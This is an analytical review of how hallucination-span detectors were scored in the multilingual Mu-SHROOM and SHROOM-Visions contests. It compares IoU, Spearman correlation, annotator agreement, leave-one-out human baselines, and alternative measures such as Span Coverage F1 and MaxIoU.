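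The organisers acknowledge that their agreement figures fall as annotators are added, and English answers had up to 12. But they say this effect does not explain all of the disagreement. Mitrović, Cornelius and colleagues (2025), in *Swushroomsia at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, found inconsistencies in the English labels that support this. In one answer, a model misspelled the French commune of Labalme, and the reference label covers the whole name. In another, a model added an "s" to Valeille, and the label covers only the "s". They found few or no such inconsistencies in Italian. Kobus and colleagues saw that annotators often left misspellings unmarked, and stopped asking their model to look for them.

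Soft labels don't reveal this kind of inconsistency, because a proportion records disagreement only within one answer. The annotators who marked "Labalme" may all have agreed, as may those who marked the "s" in "Valeille", and both answers would then show strong agreement. Yet two panels, or the same panel on two occasions, treated the same kind of error differently.

Hikal and colleagues suggest that their system did worse in English because up to 12 people annotated each answer, which made the labels less consistent. This explanation seems doubtful for the majority label, because a vote among 12 people is usually steadier than a vote among three, even though the 12 are less likely to be unanimous. The system's English IoU was 0.53 and the winner's was 0.65, so the labels were at least consistent enough for another team to do much better.

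Differences in agreement are also hard to separate from differences in how much of the text is wrong. If a detector marks every character, its IoU equals the share of the answer covered by the majority label, so its average score equals the average share of hallucinated text. Mitrović and colleagues list this score as the organisers' baseline. The best scores below are from the official leaderboard, as reported by Hailemariam and colleagues.

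| Test set | Agreement | IoU of marking everything | Best IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Spanish | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Italian | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.79 |

Italian has the highest agreement and the highest winning score, but the other three languages do not follow the pattern. English has the lowest agreement of the four and the second-highest winning score. The winning score in Spanish was the lowest of the 14 languages, but it was 0.35 above the score for marking everything, a larger gain than in English. In Chinese the gain was only 0.08. Marking everything in Swedish scored 0.54, slightly more than the winning detector in Spanish. Comparing IoU scores across languages is therefore not very informative.

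Extra characters also lower IoU more when the error is short. If the reference label is "1847" and a detector marks "in 1847", its IoU is 0.57. The same three extra characters beside a 40-character error would give an IoU of 0.93. The low Spanish scores may therefore partly reflect the small share of the text that was hallucinated, as well as the annotators' disagreement.

### A winner with a correlation of 0.01

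ATLANTIS won in Spanish with an IoU of 0.53 and a ρ of 0.01. The best Spanish ρ was 0.60 among the submissions with the teams' top IoU scores, and 0.62 among all submissions. (One appendix table in the organisers' paper has the headings for the two scores swapped, so ATLANTIS appears there to have an IoU of 0.01.)

Kobus and colleagues built the winning system by cutting the English Wikipedia into 21 million overlapping passages and retrieving the ones relevant to each question. They gave these passages, the question and the answer to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large language model from Google, and asked it to list the hallucinated parts. A short program then located those parts in the answer. Without the retrieved passages, the same model's Spanish IoU was 0.34. The team's paper reports only IoU and does not mention ρ, so it does not explain the 0.01.

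Poor detection can't explain why ρ is so low. Suppose the annotators unanimously marked 30 characters of a 100-character answer, and the detector also marked 30, including 21 of the same ones. The IoU is 21/39, or 0.54, about the same as the ATLANTIS average. If the characters the detector marked get a probability of 1 and the rest get 0, ρ is 0.57. Disagreement among the annotators would lower ρ, but not to near zero when the marks overlap the reference this well.

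ATLANTIS had a ρ of 0.0132 in Spanish, 0.0133 in German and 0 in English, the same scores as the organisers' baseline that marks every character. These scores suggest that ATLANTIS gave every character in an answer the same probability. Constant probabilities leave ρ undefined, and the scores fit a special rule that gives an answer 1 if the annotators' proportions are constant too and 0 if they are not. Under that rule, two of the 152 Spanish answers (2/152 = 0.0132), two of the 150 German answers (2/150 = 0.0133) and none of the English answers would have had constant proportions.

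ATLANTIS therefore almost certainly submitted the same probability for every character of an answer. Most likely, the team filled in its spans but left the list of probabilities empty or uniform, and the scorer used that list as submitted. If the default conversion had turned the marked spans into probabilities of 1 and 0, the Spanish ρ would have been far higher. The 0.01 does not measure how well Gemini located the errors. It also does not show that a system can be good at finding the consensus and bad at matching human variation, because the team never tried to match that variation.

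The same thing happened in English, where ATLANTIS came third on IoU, with 0.57, and had a ρ of 0.

### A useful ordering with no marks

HausaNLP, a team working on English only, had the opposite result, with a ρ of 0.42 (24th place) and an IoU of 0.03 (42nd place). The team (Bala, Abubakar and colleagues, 2025, *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3*) trained ModernBERT, a small language model suited to classifying tokens, on 400 examples they generated with ChatGPT. Their system produced both yes-or-no marks and confidence scores. They attribute the low IoU to the difficulty of finding exact boundaries, since hallucinations can be subtle and depend on context.

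The official IoU was 0.0325, exactly the score of the organisers' baseline that marks nothing. The English test set has 154 answers, and percentages given by Mitrović and colleagues imply that the majority label is empty in five of them. A detector that marks nothing scores 1 on those five and 0 on the other 149, for an average of 5/154, or 0.0325. Boundary errors would not give this number, because a detector that finds the right places but misjudges their edges still overlaps the reference, as in the "in 1847" example, which scored 0.57.

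So HausaNLP's submission probably contained no marks. The paper does not state the cutoff. If the model's probabilities were all at or below one half, a cutoff of 0.5 would have removed every mark and left the ranking intact, as happened with detector S. Such low probabilities would be unsurprising from a model with so few training examples, though an error in preparing the file could also explain the missing marks.

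Bala and colleagues also report a precision of 0.49, a recall of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.43 from their own evaluation. A detector that marked nothing could not have a recall of 0.54 on hallucinated text. But the harmonic mean of 0.49 and 0.54 is 0.51, so the reported F1 must come from averaging, perhaps over hallucinated and correct tokens together. These figures therefore don't settle what the submission contained.

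HausaNLP's detector was probably much better than its IoU indicates. Creo and colleagues' method, which looks for words to which a model specialized in the relevant language assigns a lower probability than other models do, had an English ρ of only 0.24 and still reached an IoU of 0.30. Marking every character would have scored 0.35. With a ρ of 0.42, HausaNLP could probably have scored at least that much by using the development answers to choose a lower cutoff.

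Each of these two failures shows up in only one of the scores. If the contest had reported only IoU, the Spanish winner's missing probabilities would have gone unseen, and HausaNLP's detector would have looked as if it had learned nothing.

### Ranking by IoU and ranking by ρ

In an appendix, Vázquez and colleagues also rank the teams by ρ, which changes the top team in nine of the 14 languages.

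Some of this comes from real differences in design. Mitrović and colleagues imitated a panel of 18 annotators by giving six language models three prompts each. They used the share of these artificial annotators that marked a character as the probability that the character was hallucinated. Their best ρ came from a merged panel in all ten languages they tried, but in seven of those languages their best IoU came from a single model with a single prompt. In English, a merged panel came first on ρ with 0.65, while their best IoU, from one model, was 0.50 and would have placed 12th.

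Merging runs improves ρ because a single run gives only two values, marked and unmarked, while 18 runs can give up to 19. Text that nearly every model marks then ranks above text that only a few mark, as in the annotators' proportions. The extra values affect IoU only if they move a character across the cutoff. Using more artificial annotators did not always help. The team got its best ρ in eight of the ten languages after dropping the six runs that did worst on the English development data, and in English after dropping three.

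In Swedish, the two scores can diverge widely even when no data are missing. Hikal and colleagues came second on IoU with 0.64 but had a ρ of 0.42. The best merged panel of Mitrović and colleagues, run after the deadline, had a ρ of 0.61 and would have come first on that score. Marking every character in Swedish gives an IoU of 0.54. When the majority label covers more than half of the text, a detector can have a respectable IoU while barely separating the characters that most people marked from those that few did.

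Character IoU also does not measure how the marks are arranged, and neither does ρ, because both treat an answer as a list of separate characters. Hailemariam and colleagues report that their model predicted about 138 spans averaging 1.6 characters in Chinese, where the reference labels have about 11 spans on average, each 34 characters long. An editor would find such small fragments hard to use, but they came second in that language with an IoU of 0.52.

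But many changes of rank between the two lists mean little. Vázquez and colleagues found that most differences in rank were not statistically significant. The top three teams for Spanish on ODESIA's page have IoU scores of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. If the IoU scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.35, which is plausible for scores between 0 and 1, the standard error of an average over 152 answers is 0.028. If two detectors' scores correlate at 0.5 across answers, the standard error of the difference between their averages is also 0.028, nearly three times the gap between first and second place.

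Two teams of equal ability would often swap places if the organisers drew another 152 questions, even if both sets were scored the same way. Different winners in nine languages are therefore weak evidence that the two labels measure different abilities. The 2024 contest showed that the two kinds of label can rank most teams similarly even when they put different teams first. Resampling the questions can't explain the gaps of ATLANTIS and HausaNLP, because it would not turn a ρ of 0.60 into 0.01.

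### Whether detectors fail where people disagree

Vázquez and colleagues tested whether detectors mostly fail on answers that people also dispute. If they did, the low scores would reflect the difficulty of defining the errors more than any weakness of the detectors. The correlations between the annotators' agreement on each answer and the detectors' scores on it ranged from 0.16 to 0.37 for IoU and from 0.04 to 0.27 for ρ.

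Detectors thus tend to do slightly better where annotators agree. A correlation of 0.37 corresponds to about 14% of the variation in scores, and one of 0.16 to less than 3%. Detectors often missed the marked spans even on answers where the annotators agreed, so disagreement cannot explain all of the detectors' errors.

These figures probably understate the connection, because agreement among three people is a rough measure of how disputable an answer is, and noise in a measurement pulls its correlations towards zero. If half of the variation in measured agreement were chance, the true correlation would be √2 times the measured one, or 0.52 rather than 0.37.

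Part of the correlation between annotator agreement and detector scores may come from how IoU works, not from disputed text being harder for detectors. When annotators mark different places, a majority marks less of the text, and an error of a given size lowers IoU more when the reference label is short. A detector that was equally good on all answers would therefore score lower on disputed ones. Answer length may also affect both agreement and IoU. Mitrović and colleagues saw higher IoU on shorter answers, most clearly in Italian, and a short answer gives annotators fewer places to differ. The correlations can't separate these explanations.

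The labels themselves may explain the lower range for ρ. If two of five annotators marked a phrase, a detector that marks it too loses IoU, because the phrase is not in the majority label. Under ρ it can gain, because the phrase ranks above text that nobody marked. Disagreement among annotators would then lower a detector's score less under ρ. But ρ may also be the noisier score on a single answer, which would lower its correlation with any other measure.

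### The case for publishing both labels

Once several people have marked an answer, the organisers can calculate the proportions without further annotation. Publishing only the hard label discards information they have already collected.

The majority label can omit every mark that annotators made on an answer. Five English answers have an empty majority label, but no English answer had constant proportions, so at least one annotator marked something in each of the five. In Spanish, the figures of Mitrović and colleagues imply 13 answers with an empty majority label, and at most two answers had constant proportions. So in at least 11 of the 13, someone marked an error that the hard label does not record. Some of these marks may be slips. Others may be like those on the Petra van Staveren answer, where everyone could see that something was wrong but no correction won a majority. The hard label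 does not distinguish the two cases, and a detector that marks the error scores 0 in both.

The argument for keeping the proportions does not justify scoring them with ρ. ρ ignores the absolute level of the probabilities, and it depends on how people highlight text as well as on what they think is wrong. Its special rule for constant lists can also reduce a good detector's score to 0.01.

There is also a practical reason to prefer hard labels for the main ranking. A program that highlights errors for a reader has to decide which characters to highlight, and IoU scores that decision. For a program that passes doubtful text to a human checker, the order of the passages matters more, because the checker can start with the most suspicious ones and stop when time runs out. The HausaNLP detector, as submitted, was useless for highlighting errors but might have been of some use for ordering passages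 for a checker.

Publishing the marks in detail also lets other researchers study questions the organisers did not. They have re-scored the English answers under other rules and used the Chinese answers in a study of rewriting. Scoring one annotator against the others requires each annotator's marks, not just the proportions.

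## Annotators scored against one another on the English Mu-SHROOM answers

The best English detector in Mu-SHROOM had an IoU of 0.65, which is hard to judge without knowing what a careful person would score. To find out, Belikova and Rykov held back one annotator's marks at a time, built the reference label from the others' marks, and scored the held-out annotator as if they were a detector. They did this for the 154 English test answers, using 1,665 sets of marks, or about 11 per answer. They built the reference in two ways, from the strict majority of the remaining annotators and from the union of their marks (the any-mark rule).

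The annotators' average IoU was 0.56 against the majority and 0.46 against the union. Their average exact-span F1, which counts only whole-span matches, was 0.29 against the majority and 0.07 against the union.

The answer about the Swedish Navy shows how scoring annotators against the union of the others' marks, rather than the majority, can lower the scores. Of its 11 annotators, nine apparently marked "1625", one "was founded in 1625" and one the whole sentence, which is 36 characters long without the full stop. Whichever annotator is left out, the majority of the others is "1625", so the nine score 1, the other two score 4/19 and 4/36, and the average is 0.85. The union is the whole sentence unless the annotator who marked it is left out. Against the union, the nine score only 4/36, or 0.11, the other two score 19/36 each, and the average drops to 0.19. Exact-span F1 drops from 0.82 to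 0 because no annotator's marks exactly match the union of the others'.

Some annotators score higher against a wider reference, because a person who marks a lot of text matches a union better than a majority. Belikova and Rykov also pooled the characters of all the answers before computing the scores, which gave long marks more weight. IoU was then 0.455 against the majority and 0.461 against the union, so the drop in the ordinary average probably comes from cases with little marked text, like the navy answer.

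They also compared the annotators of each answer in pairs. In 6,280 pairs, both people had marked something and their marks differed. In 1,403 of these (22.3%), one person's marks lay inside the other's and both had the same number of spans, as when one marked "1625" and the other marked "was founded in 1625". The 1,665 sets of marks on 154 answers give at least 8,168 pairs, so in at least 1,888 pairs the two people marked exactly the same characters, or at least one of them marked nothing.

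The 22.3% is a low estimate of how often people differ only over boundaries. On the black-sheep answer, annotator 1's four spans all lie inside annotator 3's single span, but the pair would not count because they marked different numbers of spans. Two people can also mark the same error with spans that only partly overlap. In *MisSpans* (2026), a dataset of false spans in fake news, agreement between two annotators was much higher when any overlap counted as a match than when the spans had to be identical.

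### Span Coverage F1

Belikova and Rykov propose a measure that disregards one kind of boundary difference. Span Coverage F1 treats each reference span as a region in which a correct mark may fall, and it gives full credit for a narrower mark inside that region. It combines two proportions:

P = (predicted spans that lie wholly inside a reference span) / (all predicted spans)

R = (reference spans that contain at least one predicted span) / (all reference spans)

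Span Coverage F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Suppose an answer reads "The lighthouse opened in 1847 and has a red roof", and the reference spans are "opened in 1847" and "a red roof". One detector marks "1847" and "red". Both marks lie inside reference spans and both reference spans contain a mark, so P, R and the score are all 1. Another detector marks "1847" and "has a red roof". The longer mark starts four characters too early, so it counts as a miss, and P, R and the score are all 0.5. IoU ranks them in the opposite order, with 7/24 (0.29) for the first detector and 14/28 (0.50) for the second.

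The annotators' average Span Coverage F1 rose from 0.41 against the majority to 0.75 against the union, while the other five measures that Belikova and Rykov tried all fell. In 376 cases, an annotator's marks lay strictly inside the union and had the same number of spans. Span Coverage F1 is 1.00 for these cases by definition, but their average IoU was 0.50. They averaged 0.28 on a measure, adapted from text detection in images, that requires the marks to cover at least 80% of a reference span.

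This tolerance is defensible. If some annotators mark a year and others mark the phrase around it, a detector that marks the year has found the error, and an IoU of 0.11 is a poor measure of its performance.

Span Coverage F1 ignores how much of each span the detector found. Belikova and Rykov tested this by marking a single character inside each reference span. The marks covered 3.1% of the reference characters on average, and IoU was 0.031, but Span Coverage F1 was 1.00. On the navy answer, with the majority label as reference, a detector that marked only the "5" would score 1 and one that marked "in 1625" would score 0. Tuning a detector for this measure would shrink every mark to the character most likely to be wrong.

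Splitting marks also raises the score. Suppose a detector marks one span inside the only reference span and another in correct text. P is 0.5, R is 1 and the score is 0.67. If the detector instead marks nine pieces of the hallucinated span, nine of its ten marks lie inside the reference and the score rises to 0.95, even though it has found less of the error and raised the same false alarm.

Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting the coverage score alongside an overlap measure such as IoU. High coverage with a low IoU then indicates that the marks are in the right places but much shorter than the reference spans. A contest that ranks teams by one number would still have to choose between the two measures.

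### The UCSC team marks the answers itself

*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* compares people with detectors directly. Members of the University of California, Santa Cruz team, which came second in English, marked the hallucinated spans in the English validation answers themselves and scored their marks against the organisers' labels.

| | IoU | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring team member | 0.37 | 0.34 |
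| Average team member | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Best team member | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Best system | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The team overstated its result when it wrote that even its best annotator did significantly worse than all of its systems. On the same answers, two systems that checked facts through a knowledge graph (a network of entities and the relations between them) had IoUs of 0.22 and 0.23, and one that used no retrieved text had 0.41.

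The team offered two explanations for its members' low scores. They did not have the exact reference texts, so they may have reached different conclusions about the facts, and their marking guidelines may have differed from the organisers'.

The first explanation fits the systems' results. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had an IoU of 0.41 without retrieved text and 0.55 with it. If the best system had more to check the answers against than the team members did, part of its lead came from better sources.

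The leave-one-out test gives some support to the second explanation. The organisers' annotators averaged 0.56 against their colleagues' majority, 0.13 more than the UCSC members averaged. The test answers they marked may have been a little easier, since UCSC's English systems averaged about 0.03 higher on them than on the validation answers, but most of the gap remains after allowing for that. The remaining gap could reflect shared instructions, shared sources or both, and its size is uncertain because there were only about 50 validation answers.

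The comparison on ρ puts a single person at a disadvantage, because one person gives only yes-or-no marks. The team combined five of its systems to imitate a panel of annotators, as Mitrović and colleagues did. On the test answers, the combination had a ρ of 0.65, and the best of the five systems had 0.55. Combining the marks of five team members would probably have raised their ρ in the same way.

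### Scoring against the closest annotator

Because its members agreed so little with one another, the UCSC team devised a measure called MaxIoU. It compares the detector's marks with each annotator's marks separately and keeps the best result:

MaxIoU = max over i of |A ∩ Bᵢ| / |A ∪ Bᵢ|

Here A is the set of characters that the detector marked, and Bᵢ is the set that annotator i marked.

MaxIoU rewards a detector for agreeing completely with one annotator. Four annotators each chose a different reading of the Petra van Staveren answer, so marking "silver" had an ordinary IoU of 0 and marking nothing had an IoU of 1. MaxIoU reverses these scores, which is more sensible for an answer that all four thought was wrong.

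MaxIoU does worse on the navy answer. A detector that marks the whole sentence matches the one annotator who did the same, so it gets a MaxIoU of 1, the same score as a detector that marks "1625" like the other nine annotators. MaxIoU doesn't account for how many annotators agree with the detector, so one careless annotator is enough to give a perfect score to a detector that makes the same mistake. On the black-sheep answer, detectors P, Q and R would all have a MaxIoU of 1, because each copies one of the three annotators.

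MaxIoU also rises with the number of annotators, since each new person adds another chance of a match. On the navy answer, the detector that marks the whole sentence has a MaxIoU of 1.00 with all 11 annotators, but would average 0.44 across all possible groups of three. English answers, with up to 12 annotators, would therefore look easier than answers marked by three people, whereas they would look harder if agreement were measured as the share of marked text that everyone marked.

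The UCSC team used MaxIoU as a target in an automatic search for a better GPT-4o prompt. The resulting prompt had a test IoU of 0.60 and a ρ of 0.55, the same as the prompt the team found by targeting ordinary IoU. The team thought the scores matched because the same model proposed the candidate prompts whatever the target was.

### A span that nobody marked

Measures like MaxIoU are based on the view that each person's marks form a complete judgement, which averaging can destroy. In *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2024) studied lawyers who highlighted the words in a client's account that placed it in an area of law, such as elder law. They warn that spans formed by majority vote "may not resemble spans produced by a real annotator".

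They illustrate the majority rule with the sentence "I was fired from work because of my complaint against my boss months ago". One lawyer marks "I was fired from work" and "my complaint against my boss". The other marks "fired from work" and "complaint against my boss months ago". The majority label consists of "fired from work" and "complaint against my boss", though neither lawyer marked the second span. On exact spans, the first lawyer's F1 is 0 and the second's is 0.5. On words, their scores are 0.82 and 0.88, because the span that neither marked lowers F1 much less when the measure gives credit for overlap.

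The majority label is still a reasonable summary in that example, but it can be worse with hallucinations. In the earlier case of the lighthouse of 1874 and the church of 1902, a model might write, "The church is older than the lighthouse." One annotator marks "church" and "lighthouse", because swapping them corrects the sentence. Another marks "older", which could become "newer". A third marks everything from "church" to "lighthouse". The majority label is then "church", "older" and "lighthouse". An editor who made both corrections would write, "The lighthouse is newer than the church", which is also wrong.

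The table compares four detectors on this sentence. The last column is each detector's average IoU with the three annotators, another way to use their marks without merging them.

| Detector's marks | IoU with majority | MaxIoU | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "older" | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| "church", "lighthouse" | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| "church", "older", "lighthouse" | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
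| "church is older than the lighthouse" | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Scoring against the majority label gives a perfect score to the one set of marks that no annotator chose, while MaxIoU ranks that set last. Averaging the separate scores gives nearly the same result as the majority label, because a compromise overlaps a little with every annotator's marks. A compromise can therefore win even when the annotators are kept separate. On the navy answer, though, the average distinguishes "1625" (0.85) from the whole sentence (0.23), which MaxIoU can't do.

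The three words in the invented set are a poor guide to what a program should correct in the text, but they are enough for a reader who only wants to know which claim to distrust.

MaxIoU can also match a detector to a different annotator on each answer. A detector could mark single words in one answer and whole sentences in another and match an annotator each time, although no annotator worked that way. Kurniawan and colleagues used a similar method, scoring each prediction against the lawyer whose spans gave it the highest F1, and they acknowledge that the best-matching lawyer is likely to change from one text to the next.

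Their experiments don't show that averaging does harm in practice. They trained one model on majority spans and another on every lawyer's spans separately, with about five lawyers per text. With BERT, an older language model, the majority version had the higher exact-span F1, 0.18 to 0.12, and the two scored the same at the word level. The majority version also did better on exact spans, 0.23 to 0.20, when they scored each prediction against the lawyer whose spans matched it best. With a newer model, DeBERTaV3, which they scored only against majority spans, the difference nearly disappeared.

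The stronger reason to publish each annotator's marks is that the organiser then doesn't have to decide in advance whether the majority, the union or the closest annotator is the right reference.

### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed with simulations that a model can exceed the agreement between annotators, especially when the annotators are noisy and differ in how they classify. Researchers often assume that it can't. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* is that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound for a classifier, and on three of the datasets the classifiers were already close to it.

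Suppose that 12 people mark a text and each independently gets 20% of the characters wrong. Two of them agree on a character when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A detector that made no mistakes would agree with each person on 80% of the characters, more than the 68% on which two people would agree.

The difference is larger against a majority, because the majority outvotes most individual slips. The majority of 11 people would be right on about 99% of the characters. A twelfth person, whose own slips remain, would agree with that majority on 79%, and a detector that got 10% of the characters wrong would agree with it on 89%. A detector can therefore beat the average person just by making fewer slips, without any information that the group lacks.

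Annotators differ by habit as well as by accident, and a detector can learn the majority's habits. *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems*, a paper on programs that assign diagnosis codes to medical texts, points out that the annotators never saw the majority labels, while a program trained on those labels can model them directly. On the test texts, one annotator had F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.67 against the other two but 0.79 against an automatic system. The UCSC team's best system had a similar advantage, because the team tuned its prompt on labelled answers. Tuning raised GPT-4o's validation IoU from 0.44, about what the team members averaged, to 0.57. Tuning doesn't fully explain how a model could outscore the team members, since GPT-4o-mini reached 0.55 with an untuned prompt.

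A high score against a combined label is therefore weak evidence of how a detector compares with a person, unless people are scored in the same way. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models rate scientific figures, two human raters were within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, while the best model was within one point of the raters' average 93.4% of the time. The paper warns against calling this superhuman. If two people rate a figure 2 and 4, they are two points apart, but a model that answers 3 matches their average exactly.

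*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports both comparisons for a model that graded 168 images alongside four people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, pairs of people averaged 0.53. The model scored between 0.53 and 0.58 against each person, so it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. It scored 0.73 against the majority of the four. The fairest test in the paper correlates each person's grades with the average of the other three, which gave 0.59 to 0.66. The model's correlation with the average of all four was slightly higher, at 0.70, but part of that lead may come from the average of four people being steadier than the average of three.

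A test that scores an annotator against the majority needs to leave that annotator out of the majority. When Kurniawan and colleagues scored the best lawyer on each text against the majority, the word F1 was 0.94, but that lawyer's own marks had helped to form the majority. They acknowledge this and suggest leaving one annotator out, as Belikova and Rykov did. The Mu-SHROOM annotators' average character F1 against the majority was only 0.65, though the task was different and the score was an average across annotators, not that of the best one on each text.

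On this fairer basis, the annotators score 0.56, slightly below the third-placed English team (0.57) and well below the winner (0.65). If scores vary between answers as much as assumed earlier for Spanish, the winner's lead of 0.09 is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. With 11 annotators, the leave-one-out label is slightly stricter than the official one, because it needs six votes out of ten rather than six out of 11. That difference is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

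On this evidence, the best detectors predict the majority label better than an average annotator does. That is a narrower claim than the UCSC team's conclusion that a simple prompt with good context can detect hallucinations with "better-than-human accuracy". Some annotators may still do better than any detector, and the majority label can be wrong.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that a model's agreement with the combined human label is a lower bound on its true accuracy under one condition. Where the human label is wrong, the model must be more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. A detector that imitates its annotators can break this condition. Kobus and colleagues' decision to ignore misspellings may be an example. If those misspellings are errors, the detector now misses them as the annotators did, and its agreement with the annotators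 on those words overstates its accuracy.

A detector can still match the labels only up to a limit, because another group of annotators would have produced a different majority. One way to estimate this limit is to split each answer's annotators into two panels and score one panel's majority against the other's. On the navy answer, any two panels of five or six would both choose "1625". On an answer like the one about Petra van Staveren, the result could depend on who was in which panel. The estimate would be somewhat low, because half the annotators give a noisier majority than all of them, and a good detector could beat it for the same reason that it beats one person. The English answers have enough annotators for this test, but a dataset with three per answer does not.

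## SHEEP and SHROOM-Visions: counting a character that any one annotator marked

A majority vote among 11 annotators is fairly stable, but few dataset projects have the budget for 11 annotators per answer. Nearly all of the 20,000 answers in SHEEP, the source of the black-sheep answer, have three annotators. SHROOM-Visions, the 2026 contest on SHEEP, dropped Mu-SHROOM's majority rule and counted a character as hallucinated if any one annotator had marked it.

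Mickus and colleagues built SHEEP to find out whether errors written by people could replace errors made by models in a benchmark. Model errors date quickly, because a benchmark made from last year's models may not resemble what current ones get wrong. The images and questions come from two collections: HaloQuest, with its false-premise questions, and VISaGE, which has photographs of objects with odd features, such as a three-legged cat, and questions about those features. Five vision-language models answered the questions. One was Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, and the other four had 8 billion each. SHEEP has 5,000 items in each of English, French, Italian and Chinese, from three sources:

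- **Random outputs:** 2,300 per language, with 460 from each model.
- **Preselected outputs:** 2,300 per language. Gemma 3 read all the outputs and guessed which type of error each contained. The team kept every output that Gemma 3 thought had a misreading or a miscount, which were rare, and balanced the rest as well as it could.
- **Human-written answers:** 400 per language. Writers composed 100 answers in each language, each with a deliberate error. The team machine-translated them into the other three languages and corrected the translations by hand.

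Each language had 12 annotators, except French, which had 11. Each annotator annotated about 1,250 answers in a month and labeled every span they marked with one of five types.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | something that is not in the image | "an umbrella", when there is none |
| Mischaracterization | something in the image, wrongly described | a van called a bus |
| OCR problem | misread text | "SHOP" for a sign that reads "STOP" |
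| Miscounting | a wrong quantity | "three people", when there are two |
| Other | anything else | annotators had to explain in a comment |

### Agreement by source

Annotators agreed least on random outputs and most on human-written answers. In this table, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Agreement on | Random | Preselected | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hallucination | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
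| Type, all answers | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Type, where all annotators found a hallucination | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

(One appendix table in the SHEEP paper seems to have two of its headings for type agreement swapped. The values here are the ones that match the paper's other tables.)

The presence score is 1 − 2D, where D is the share of annotator pairs who disagreed on whether an answer contained any hallucination. A score of 0.41 means that 29.5% of pairs disagreed. When three annotators split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so the share of answers with a split is 1.5 times D. Annotators split on 44% of random outputs, 41% of preselected ones and 32% of human-written answers.

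Mickus and colleagues measured agreement on spans by averaging the IoU between pairs of annotators. On preselected outputs, the average was 0.42 when types were ignored and 0.31 when they also had to match. Ignoring types, the average over all model outputs was 0.35 in English, 0.39 in French and 0.43 in Italian and Chinese. Half of the outputs were random and half preselected, so the average for random outputs works out to about 0.38. The highest average for any one model's outputs was 0.45, and annotators agreed no more on any model's outputs than on the human-written answers.

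The instructions given to the writers explain some of the difference. Each answer had to contain one type of error and otherwise be coherent, and an annotator had to be able to find the error from the image without searching the web. These instructions exclude many of the claims that annotators disagree about, such as a plausible guess at where a photograph was taken. Annotators usually marked exactly one span in a human-written answer.

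The scoring method also explains part of it. Nearly every human-written answer has an error, and the presence score rises when annotators almost always give the same verdict. If each annotator independently marked something in a random 88% of answers, two of them would disagree on 21% of answers and the presence score would be 0.58, even though their choices were unrelated. In the English test set, no annotator marked anything in 1.3% of the human-written answers, compared with 29.6% of the random ones.

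The measure of type agreement corrects for chance, but it still depends on the mix of errors. The people who wrote the human-written answers aimed for equal numbers of inventions, mischaracterizations, misreadings and miscounts. In SHEEP's training data, which has only model outputs, Ehsan and colleagues found that 80 to 88% of errors were inventions or mischaracterizations, the two types that annotators most often confused with each other. The human-written answers therefore have a larger share of misreadings and miscounts, which are easier to classify.

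Annotators did not always agree even when an error had been planted, because some annotators marked nothing in those answers. Agreement was higher on human-written answers, but by no more than it varied between models. Presence agreement ranged from 0.30 on Qwen3-VL's outputs to 0.50 on Gemma 3's.

### The contest's three scores

SHROOM-Visions drew 27 teams and 623 submissions. Its test set has 4,898 answers, about 1,200 per language, and includes all the human-written ones, so teams could not train their detectors on those.

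Two of the contest's scores are ρ and IoU, as in 2025. Under the formula in the overview by Vázquez and colleagues, IoU counts a character that any one annotator marked. The contest website, Helsinki-NLP's *Welcome to Shroom-visions*, does not give this threshold.

The published results confirm that the organisers applied the any-mark rule. In English, their baseline, which marks nothing, scored 0.155 on both ρ and IoU, and 15.5% of the references are empty. Under a majority rule, more references would have been empty for IoU than for ρ, so the baseline's IoU would have been higher than its ρ, as it was in Mu-SHROOM.

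An empty prediction gets an IoU of 1 if the reference is also empty, and 0 otherwise. In the same results, the baseline that marked nothing scored 0.155 in English, 0.168 in French, 0.163 in Italian and 0.255 in Chinese, in each case the share of answers that no annotator marked. The overview states that items with empty predictions or references get 1.0, but read literally, that rule would have given this baseline a perfect score.

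The contest's third score also accounts for the type of error, by computing ρ separately for each type that appears in the reference or the prediction and averaging the results. In the overview's sample item, a model described the writing on a protest banner as including "mathematical symbols such as a fraction and an equation with a negative sign". Two annotators marked the whole passage as "other". The third marked only "a fraction and" and "with a negative sign", as an "OCR problem" (misread text). All three marked these two pieces, so their soft label for plain ρ is 1. For the typed score, the same pieces have soft labels of 0.67 under "other" and 0.33 under "OCR problem", and a detector has to match both.

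Kulakov and colleagues measured how much the types affect the score. When their system gave every span the most common type, its typed score was 0.25. Using a classifier to choose the type raised this to 0.34, while plain ρ rose only from 0.463 to 0.467.

### Text that only one person marked

A majority rule would have removed most of the reference, since 80 to 86% of SHEEP's marked characters have only one annotator's mark.

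Suppose an answer has 1,000 characters. Nobody marked 830 of them, one annotator marked 140, two marked 20 and all three marked 10. These are roughly SHEEP's overall proportions. The any-mark label covers 170 characters and the majority label covers 30. A detector that reproduced the majority label exactly would have a ρ of 0.45 and, under the contest's rule, an IoU of 30/170, or 0.18. One that reproduced the any-mark label would have a ρ of 0.997 and an IoU of 1.

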